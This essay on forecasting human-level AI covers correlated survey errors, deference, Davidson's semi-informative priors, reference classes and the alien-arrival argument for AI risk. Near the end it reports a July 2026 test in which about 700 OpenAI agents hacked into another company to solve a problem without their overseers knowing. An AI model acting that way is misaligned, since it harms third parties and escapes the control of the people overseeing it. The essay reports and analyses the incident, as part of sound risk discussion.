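A third option is to give more weight to people who know the subject. However, *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 technical report on an AI forecasting system, cites research in which subject experts were often poor forecasters in their own field. The report adds that superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily transfer to a new field, so the experts' poor record doesn't establish that superforecasters should count for more.

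Whose forecasts count for more can matter less than people arguing about it suggest. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot in which experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would triple its pace before 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 14%. Giving the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters gives 17%, and the reverse gives 11%. Any weighting gives a result between 8% and 20%, and changing the weights won't help if both groups have overlooked the same thing.

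### How many independent opinions are there?

A large survey of AI researchers may be weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging the answers cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and hear the same talks, so if the field has misjudged how hard research is to automate, most of them will be wrong in the same direction.

Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. If each person's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two people have correlation r, the average of n people has an error with variance

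(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For the 1,580 respondents to ESPAI's 2024 round, this gives:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Independent opinions (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.2 between respondents, which is quite modest, the whole survey of 1,580 people gives about as much information as five independent people. A hundred respondents would have given as much as 4.8, so the other 1,480 add almost nothing. However many people respond, the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here.

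The value of 0.2 for r is only an illustration. The real value is the correlation between people's errors, which nobody can measure until the milestone arrives. The wide scatter of answers in ESPAI doesn't show that r is small. Suppose each researcher's date is off by a shared error of typically 10 years and a personal error of typically 20. The answers will vary widely, yet r is 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. Averaging 1,580 people's answers reduces the effect of the personal errors to about six months but leaves the shared error unchanged. The narrow band that AI Impacts draws around its average curve covers only the personal errors.

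Surveying another thousand machine-learning researchers would therefore add very little to the thousand before them, while surveying thirty people who learned about AI in a different way, and who make different mistakes, could add a good deal. The same reasoning supports weighting by group rather than by respondent when combining surveys, since ESPAI's many respondents would otherwise dominate the result.

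### Deference

Forecasters' errors are most alike when they copy each other. In the forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the writer suspects that few of the people who state a timeline have worked it out themselves, and that all the knowledge in circulation may come from about ten people. If four colleagues all say 2030 because they trust a fifth who says 2030, a listener hears five forecasts when there is only one. Each of the four may then become more confident because the others agree.

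Deferring is often sensible, because most people have no time to study the question and somebody who has spent years on it probably has a better answer. It does harm when people pass that answer on as their own. The post suggests naming the source, as in "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" (meaning the forecaster Ajeya Cotra). A listener who hears that from four people knows to count Cotra once. It also helps to ask anyone who states a date what they would have said before hearing other people's dates.

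Brundage reviewed his own forecasts and found that he did best where he knew the area or could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on conversations with a few bullish experts.

Organised panels have this problem too. XPT participants worked in teams, and over the tournament the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other's arguments, or they may just have moved towards the group. Either way, their closer agreement at the end isn't fresh evidence for the date they agreed on. The scoring could have encouraged it, because on long-range questions the Institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for matching other forecasters' answers when the truth is decades away. (The AI experts on that question numbered only nine, so one or two stubborn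 people could account for their growing spread.)

ESPAI's respondents answer alone, which protects them from this kind of pressure. But few of them had thought much about the timing, so many must have got their impression from elsewhere, probably from colleagues and headlines.

### Who deserves more weight?

Academic AI researchers know the technical problems, and most have little to gain from any particular date. They are also the only group that has been surveyed repeatedly over a long period, and their 2016 forecasts of narrow tasks were fairly accurate. But selection bias makes their dates earlier, since people who think a field is hopeless seldom join it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that this shifts the median by less than a few decades, which could still be a large bias. The effect is clearest among people who work on AGI specifically. In AI Impacts' collection,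 AGI researchers who made predictions after 2000 had a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers.

Staff at frontier companies are probably the best informed about the next year or two, but they also have the strongest reasons to expect success, and they often own shares in the company. Their leaders have made many predictions but have very little track record, because a date without a probability can't be given a Brier score.

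Superforecasters have the best-documented skill, but they have shown it mostly on other subjects, such as elections and wars, and over periods of months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) defines them as people who finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, or who were highly accurate on the geopolitical questions of a public website. So far they have done worse than experts at forecasting AI benchmark results. They also have some commercial interest through Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company disputes reports that AI would soon overtake its forecasters, stressing that the benchmark behind those reports favours questions rich in data. Its objections are reasonable, but it isn't a neutral party. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel nevertheless gave a median date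 of 2028 for AI beating the benchmark's superforecaster score, two years earlier than the experts' median.

People who forecast AI timelines for a living, like those at the AI Futures Project, have thought hardest about the question and usually publish their reasoning, so others can find mistakes in it. But almost all of them already believed that AI could change the world soon when they took up this work. They also read and cite each other often, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. And when a forecaster becomes known for predicting a particular date, changing it can be awkward.

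No group is ahead on every count, and their track records differ too little to justify ignoring any of them. A sensible compromise is to start with equal weights, then lean towards people with technical knowledge on questions about software over the next few years, and much less so on dates decades away, for which nobody has a track record. What happens by 2030 will provide some evidence for changing these weights, because the groups' forecasts for that year are far apart. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, and its AI experts gave 9%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who follow AI closely, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023, though it used a different definition.

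## What do past technologies and research goals suggest?

The forecasters scored so far all relied on their own judgment. Another way to get a probability is to look up how long similar projects took, as Kahneman's colleague did with the curriculum teams. This is difficult for human-level AI because nobody has achieved it in 70 years, and that record doesn't mean the chance next year is zero.

### Laplace's rule of succession

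The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the reverse of this problem. He considered an observer who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. If she uses the observed frequency as the probability, tomorrow's sunrise is certain, even if N is only three. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% when N is three. This is the frequency she would get by adding one sunrise and one failure to her observations.

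For AI, the count usually starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. If each year is a trial, there have been 70 failures, and the rule gives human-level AI a 1 in 72 chance next year.

The rule also covers longer periods, and it is easy to generalise. Let the forecaster begin with one imaginary success and b imaginary failures (Laplace's b is 1). After n real failures, the next trial fails with probability (n + b)/(n + b + 1). The chance that the next m trials all fail is

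(n + b)/(n + b + 1) × (n + b + 1)/(n + b + 2) × … × (n + b + m − 1)/(n + b + m)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + b)/(n + b + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m/(n + b + m)

With n = 70, b = 1 and m = 10, this is 10/81, or about 12% over the next ten years.

The same formula gives absurd results for 1956, however. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%, and if it lasts two years, the chance falls to 83%.

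Laplace's rule goes wrong because it ignores everything people know before the first trial. In Davidson's example, the rule suggests that a building that has stood for a month will probably last about another month, but most buildings last much longer. People also know that most ambitious research projects don't succeed in their first year.

### Davidson's version

Davidson keeps the formula but sets b using the first-trial probability, which is how likely success would have seemed in the first year of trying, given the record of similar projects. If that probability is 1/300, b is 299. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses some knowledge of past projects but none of how AI works. It represents what someone might reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI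 as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Research is only some of those tasks, so AI that could match human researchers should arrive no later than AGI.

The first-trial probability has a simple meaning. Setting m equal to b when n is 0 gives exactly 50%, so a forecaster who chooses 1/300 expected in 1956 that AGI would take 299 years, give or take a great deal. (This is true only with one imaginary success. Davidson also tries half a success, which makes forecasts fall faster after failures, but the difference is small when the first-trial probability is low.)

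The other main choice is when to start counting. A case can be made for 2000, since that is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith thinks the brain uses. Failures before then might tell us little. The chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 comes out as follows:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
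|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of start date changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. It makes little difference with a first-trial probability of 1/300, because 44 extra failures are few compared with the 299 imaginary failures built into that probability. The first-trial probability, which nobody can observe, affects the estimate far more than the start date does.

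Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, so even an implausibly early start date lowers the estimated chance of AGI less than it would if every year counted equally. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and an equal weighting would then make the chance tiny. But because technology advanced much more slowly in the ancient world, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only about 139 modern ones.

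The table weakens a common sceptical argument, that researchers have failed for 70 years and so are unlikely to succeed soon. Seventy years of failure are enough to lower the ten-year chance to about 12%, even for a forecaster who started out very hopeful. She could reach 1% only if she had thought in 1956 that AGI would take about 900 years, and then her pessimism would have little to do with the failures since.

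### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson takes his first-trial probability from four reference classes. The last column below puts his figures into the formula, counting from 1956:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
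| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant and lists 11 successes in it, with a median completion time of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031, but the list contains only successes. If there were another 11 goals that nobody ever reached, only about a quarter of all 22 would have succeeded within 75 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/226. Davidson adjusts for this bias in his cautious figure, but the adjustment is a guess because there is no list of the failures.

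The second class is a check on the first. If scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each has a good chance of arriving this decade, we should expect several to arrive. Davidson expects an average of fewer than 0.5 per decade, which limits how high the first-trial probability can be.

For the third class, he assumes that history has had two developments as transformative as AGI would be, and he adjusts for technology's faster progress in recent times. AGI can't be more likely than transformative developments in general, so this class too gives only an upper limit. The fourth class has the best data, which AI Impacts collected, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

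From these arguments, Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300. He calls all four fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also tries a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because research usually gets harder as a field advances, so a thousand extra researcher-years should achieve less now than in the 1960s.

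If the total grows by 11% a year, which is roughly how fast AI publications had been growing, each year contains about 10.5 trials. At the 4.3% average for American research, it contains about 4.2. So a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The forecaster then has about 174 years of failure behind her instead of 70, but the next ten years count as 25. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in that decade rises from 2.6% to 5.0%. (This assumes that AI research has grown at the same rate since 1956, which is a big simplification.)

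In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson estimated that this computing power grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. He expected it to grow by about 3 more by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and by about 6 more if it cost $100 billion. In his central case, the chance of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036 is 7% under the first assumption and 13% under the second. The $100 million assumption was meant to be conservative, and it was out of date by 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

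Davidson also considers speculative comparisons with biology. In one, he assumes a 50% chance that AGI will exist once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. In another, the threshold is the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which he puts at a hundred million billion times as much. Including these comparisons raises his best estimate for the computing version to 15%.

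To combine the versions, he gives each a starting weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from any version that had expected AGI by 2020. For example, if two models started at 50% each, and one had given AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then while the other had given it 1%, the first model's weight would fall to 17%. The same procedure shows another fault in Laplace's rule. Someone who used the rule and started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would have been 94% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible.

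Davidson's final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More pessimistic assumptions gave 1% and 5%, and more optimistic ones gave 18% and 35%. He also calculated that the 2036 estimate should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

### What the reviewers objected to

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's report, the report's basic assumption is that attempts to develop AGI are a series of Bernoulli trials, each with the same chance of success. Real research doesn't work like this, because each year builds on the last. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1990, yet the model treats the first year as the most likely. Davidson discusses this objection in his reply to two of his reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

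He tested how much this unrealistic assumption matters by simulating projects with several steps that researchers must complete in order. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI starts much lower than the simple model's and overtakes it after about 50 years. From then on, the two agree to within a factor of two, if both models initially give the same chance of success in the first 100 years. So the assumption has little effect on a forecast made today.

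But they agree only because the simulated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. Suppose she knew that three unrelated problems remained, each unsolved after 70 years of work. Even if each had Laplace's generous 12% chance of being solved in the next ten years, the chance of solving all three would be only 0.2%. Real forecasters have opinions about what is missing, which Davidson deliberately leaves out.

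Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. Davidson partly addresses this by averaging over several models. Still, a figure like 2.6% can look well established when it is closer to a guess, and his range of 1% to 18% is probably more useful than his 8%.

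Reviewers of Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* suggested other reference classes for AGI, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. They also suggested looking at how long ideas took to be realised, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson lists these classes but doesn't work out what they imply. Most of them would presumably make AGI look more distant.

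A harsher critic, commenting under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong, called the approach useless and thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone give it a probability. The phrase is artificial, but a forecaster can avoid it by asking how long, in 1956, a project like AGI would have seemed likely to take. If her median is 299 years, she has set the first-trial probability at 1/300 without mentioning trials. It is harder to say whether she has any good basis for choosing 299 years instead of 100, and on that question the critic has a point.

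### Partial success in 2025 and 2026

The model's only new input each year is whether AGI exists. The year 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by the company's own grading, therefore counts the same as 1957. Each year without AGI lowers the forecast slightly, even if AI improved more that year than in any previous year.

The model should count 2026 as a failure rather than a quarter of a success, because success means the arrival of AGI, and the tasks that Claude leads may be the easiest quarter of the work. The model's answer is then a starting point to update using evidence the model left out, as Davidson himself recommends. In 2021, he expected such evidence to lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near able to write a novel, run a company or do scientific research. By late 2026, the same kind of evidence at least partly supports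 raising it.

The update is easiest to calculate using odds. The model's odds of success in the next m years are m to (n + b), or 10 to 369 for the next ten years with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recent progress would be if AGI were coming within that period than if it were not. A ratio of 5 raises the ten-year chance from 2.6% to about 12%, and a ratio of 20 raises it to 35%.

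Forecasters have to estimate the ratio themselves, but they can use the formula to work out what ratio someone else's forecast implies. LEAP's experts gave AGI, under a fairly similar definition, about a 20% chance by 2039. The model gives 3.4% for the same 13 years. To move from 3.4% to 20%, a forecaster has to think that the evidence she has seen about AI is about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it doesn't. That ratio doesn't seem too high, given how much of the work at AI companies has shifted from people to AI in a year. Someone who thinks these systems are good at routine work but no closer to real discovery might choose a ratio of 2, which would give a probability below 7%.

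A forecaster who divides the path to human-level AI research into steps can count OpenAI's research intern as a completed step, if they accept the company's measurements. Davidson's multi-step models assume that the difficulty of each step is unrelated to that of the others, so completing one leaves fewer steps but doesn't change how hard the rest are expected to be. He admits that this assumption is unrealistic. If steps that depend on similar methods tend to be similarly hard, completing several quickly should also make the remaining ones look easier.

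It helps to decide in advance which successes would count, because almost any year's news can be made to look like a breakthrough or a disappointment afterwards. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

### Extrapolating from the progress so far

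Davidson says that when people can track the fraction of a goal they have achieved, as with the number of transistors on a chip, extending the trend is usually better than counting failures. A forecaster who could measure how far AI had come would therefore have little need to count failures.

In an informal survey that he began in about 2012, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. Most said 5 to 10%, with little sign of acceleration. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same pace, it needs another T(1 − f)/f years. Melanie Mitchell's answer of 5% for reasoning by analogy therefore implies another 380 years. From the answers as a whole, Hanson expected human-level AI to take two to four centuries.

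ESPAI asked a similar question, and its 2023 answers gave a median of 19 years. A researcher with five years in her area would get that result if she said her area had covered about 21% of the distance in that time, or roughly 4% a year. Mitchell's answer works out at 0.25% a year.

Part of this sixteenfold difference is probably real, because the surveys asked about different periods, and most of the period Hanson's researchers had in mind came before neural networks transformed the field. Hanson also spoke to a few veterans he happened to meet, while ESPAI's typical respondent had started recently, perhaps because their area was booming. Critics of Hanson's method also point out that AI has since solved some of the tasks in question, so the same researchers would now give much larger fractions.

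Both surveys relied on respondents' estimates of how much of the progress needed for human-level ability had already been made, and respondents can't know how hard the unsolved part is. We also can't use progress in a typical area to date the arrival of a human-level researcher, who needs many abilities at once. If research required ten unrelated abilities, and each had an even chance of reaching human level within 19 years, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 1 in 1,000. In practice the abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be much higher, but still below 50%.

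The straight line through Anthropic's two measurements uses the same method and reaches 100% in early 2028. The method has therefore given estimates of about two years, 19 years and several centuries, depending on whose progress forecasters extend and how they measure it. It suited transistor counts because everybody agreed on the unit and the pace was steady for decades, but research ability has no agreed unit.

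### Which class does AI belong to?

People can put AI in several classes that give very different answers.

**Ambitious research goals** are probably the closest match, since they also involve a scientific field deliberately trying to build something, which seems to be the most relevant feature. But forecasters have to decide which goals were ambitious and when work on them began. Flight, for example, took two thousand years if work began with the ancient Greeks, but only about a century if it began with the first serious glider experiments.

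**General-purpose technologies** are those that change most of the economy, such as steam power and electricity. How often they appear depends on how large an effect is required. There have been several in the past two centuries if electricity and the computer count, but only two in about ten thousand years if the list is limited to farming and industry. The class is also defined by technologies' effects, which are only loosely related to how hard the technologies were to invent.

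**Failed AI predictions** are a reference class that sceptics often cite. Every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed has been wrong, but as with the failures that Armstrong and Sotala counted, no other result was possible before human-level AI arrived. In 1902, every prediction of powered aeroplanes whose date had passed had also been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. The class is good evidence that confident predictors deserve less trust, but almost no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

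**Growth transitions** are rare occasions when the whole economy starts growing much faster. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Two transitions are too few to predict the timing of the next one well. If the gap between transitions is measured in years, the next might be thousands of years away. Hanson instead measures the gap in doublings of the economy, which could put the next transition within this century.

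### The dispute over the outside view

In 2008, Hanson had a long debate on his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that centred on Hanson's growth transitions. They disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might get far ahead of the rest of the world in a very short time. Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread across many people and places, as they had in the earlier transitions.

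Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. If students have always finished their essays later than they predicted, the next student probably will too. But he thought an AI rewriting its own design differed too much from the invention of farming for farming to be a useful guide. In such cases, he preferred to reason about causes and accept rough conclusions without dates. Hanson replied, in effect, that theories about causes are easy to invent, and that he trusted ideas people had already tested on many other cases.

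Each was right about the weakness of the other's method. Two transitions with different causes are much weaker evidence than a thousand late essays, and calling the comparison an outside view doesn't make it more reliable. But if the forecaster discards the reference class, she is left with a theory she can't check against past cases, and people who reason that way about their own projects tend to be overconfident. When forecasting dates, a class with two members should widen a forecaster's range but not move its centre much.

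Arguments about which reference class AI belongs to can go on indefinitely, and critics call them "reference class tennis". One side says that AI is a new general-purpose technology, the other says that it is one more failed prophecy, and neither can settle the argument because there is no rule for choosing between the classes. Yudkowsky complained that people also use the outside view to end a conversation, by announcing AI's class and treating any detail about AI itself as special pleading.

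Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and name the specific method they mean. He had noticed that they applied the phrase to using reference classes, but also to extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds strange. The evidence that outside views are accurate comes largely from studies of reference classes, on questions where similar cases are plentiful. Calling another method an "outside view" can therefore make it seem better supported than it is.

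His advice is easy to follow and would prevent a good deal of confusion. Saying that "the outside view" favours a particular date doesn't explain why, because someone could use the term for extending METR's time horizons, quoting ESPAI's median or using Davidson's formula. METR's horizons might suggest automated research within a few years. ESPAI's median year for HLMI was 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the 2024 round, while Davidson's formula gives AGI less than a one in ten chance by 2036.

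### Testing a reference class

Forecasters who disagree about which reference class to use can still agree on what makes one useful. A forecaster should write down the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and the rule should be clear enough that someone else could apply it and get nearly the same list. "Ambitious technology" is too vague unless the forecaster defines "ambitious". The list must also include goals that nobody reached, which are harder to find because people rarely write about them.

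It should have been possible for the cases to turn out differently. Failed AI predictions don't pass, for the reason given above.

Forecasters can also check a first-trial probability by applying it to other technologies in the same reference class. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's work, observed that his prior should also fit technologies such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Suppose there are ten such projects, all started in 1956. Under Laplace's rule, the expected number that succeed in the next ten years is about 1.2. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it is about 0.25, which seems much closer to how often such technologies arrive. A forecaster who accepts 1/300 for AGI but finds it ridiculous for mind reading should explain why she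 treats them differently.

If several reference classes are suitable, a forecaster should compare the answers they give. Davidson's four classes, counted from 1956, give a 0.3% to 8% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. That range is wide, but all of it is well below 50%, so anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2036 has to rely on evidence about AI itself.

The most convincing test of the method would be to apply it to past technologies. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, giving each a first-trial probability by the same rules, and checking how many arrived on schedule, but he left this as future work. Without such a test, 1/300 is a considered guess with no track record, much like the survey answers it was meant to check.

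## Does the alien-arrival argument show that we should act now?

Forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098, and base rates can't settle which is right. The alien-arrival argument is a reply to people who pick one of the later dates and conclude that they needn't think about the matter yet. It holds that even if they are right about the date, a few decades may not be a good reason to wait.

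### From a text message to an invasion fleet

An early version appeared in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014, in an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) imagined a text message from a superior alien civilisation: "We'll arrive in a few decades." They asked whether we would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here". They thought we probably wouldn't, but that this was more or less what was happening with AI. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, published on 1 May, has almost the same wording, but with "message" in place of "text message".

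The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, used the argument to answer researchers who said that superintelligent AI was 50 or 100 years away. One of them had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called this appeal to time "a total non sequitur" and borrowed an analogy from Russell, in which aliens send the message: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready."

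Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) tells the story as an exchange of emails. According to Time's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens write "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years" and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell told the magazine that humanity had "returned to the office" in March 2023, when he and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

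Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, compares AI to an alien invasion fleet rather than a message from aliens. In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns*, an interviewer summarises his view that we should be as concerned as if we had spotted such a fleet through a telescope. A December blog post, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), says the fleet would arrive in ten years, though the words it attributes to Hinton read like a paraphrase. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a July session in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton still spoke of AIs as new beings and believed they would soon be much smarter than people.

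The historian Yuval Noah Harari also compares AI to aliens, but his comparison has no arrival date. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes him as saying that the threat is coming from California instead of outer space. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, he was more interested in why developers say they can't slow down. He is warning about what AI is, so his comparison doesn't help us decide whether a distant date justifies waiting.

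The story has become more frightening over the years. The aliens' notice has shrunk from a few decades to ten years, and "We'll arrive" has become "Be warned" and then an invasion. The 2014 version gave no hint that the aliens were hostile, so readers had to assume it themselves, as Hawking had already done in *Hawking* (2010), a blog post that quotes him comparing an alien visit to Columbus's landing in America. The invasion version makes the hostility explicit.

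The aliens' arrival dates aren't forecasts of AI either. Hanson's review of the book, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's timeline as "say eighty years", far longer than his aliens would take to arrive.

### The argument in numbered steps

None of these speakers sets out the whole argument. Filled in, it goes something like this:

1. If a far more capable civilisation announced that it would land in a few decades, we should start preparing at once.
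2. We should prepare because the aliens are certain to come, may well be dangerous, and would do less harm if we were ready. The distance of the date doesn't cancel these reasons.
3. AI far more capable than people is certain to come too, perhaps within a few decades.
4. It may well be dangerous.
5. Preparation would reduce the harm.
6. So we should start preparing for AI at once.

The alien story supports only the first two steps, but they are enough to refute the argument that we can ignore AI because it is 50 years away. That argument assumes that nothing 50 years away deserves attention now, and a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes a general rule. The story provides one if governments *should* prepare for the aliens, whether or not they really would.

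The alien story is a good reply to people who argued against acting now only because AI was far off. But the Mars comparison may contain a better objection than Harris allows, which is that nobody can do useful work yet because the problem depends on technology that doesn't exist. The alien story doesn't show that preparation would help, even against the aliens. We would know nothing from the message about their weapons or wishes, and a civilisation that can cross interstellar space might easily defeat anything we built in 50 years. Our feeling that we had to do something wouldn't be evidence that it would work.

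*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 AI experts considered 24 risks in late 2025, looking ahead to 2030. If things went on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If people adopted practical safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts seem to think preparation helps, although a risk could drop off the list by falling only from 11% to 9%, and nobody has observed the safeguards working. The remaining five included dangerous AI capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks, so the experts were less hopeful about the dangers most like an alien arrival than about most of the others.

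Harris does defend the claim that AI is certain to come. He assumes that intelligence is information processing, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. If all this is true, he argues, any rate of progress will eventually produce AI. But that could take 500 years. His assumptions don't imply a date, so he has to take the 50-year figure from the researchers he is arguing with.

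### How AI differs from the aliens

The aliens announce an arrival date and keep to it, but forecasters can give only a wide range of dates for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. A closer analogy, based on what the panel's experts said about AGI, would be a message giving a 20% chance that the aliens land by 2039, a 40% chance that they land by 2050 and a 20% chance that they don't land this century.

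Most people who received that message would probably still want somebody to work on the problem. Defenders of the argument point out that a wide range of possible dates includes early ones. Russell calls the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable and thinks it could come suddenly if only one breakthrough is missing. This reply is sound, but it changes the argument. Preparing at once seems obvious when the landing is certain, but if the chance is 40% by 2050, people would want to know how long the preparation takes and what it costs, neither of which is in the story.

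Aliens would also come with their own motives, whereas people design and train AI, and presumably wouldn't train it to conquer them. Harris replies that the danger doesn't depend on malice. We don't hate ants, but we destroy them without a second thought when we want to build where they live. A machine much more capable than us could treat us the same way if its goals differed from ours even slightly.

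The events of July 2026 give this reply some support. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the hack. The incident shows that developers can train a system and still be surprised by how it pursues a goal, though one incident during a security test is very far from the destruction of humanity.

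Hinton's own proposal depends on people being able to shape AI, which they couldn't do with approaching aliens. He wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. According to Zhao (2025), he reasons that a system with such instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. Nobody knows how to build in such instincts reliably. Still, because people make AI, we have less reason to expect danger than we would with aliens, and more reason to think preparation could help.

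The aliens also land all at once, while AI improves from model to model. Researchers can study each system before the next one exists, and they learned a lot from the July attack, in which nobody died. Some preparation therefore seems better left until later, when there will be more to study.

Harris answers that the last steps could be too fast to follow. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biological ones, he says, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is right, but research also involves waiting for experiments. If that takes a tenth of the team's time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to ten times, however fast the machine thinks, so in a week it could do at most what the team does in ten.

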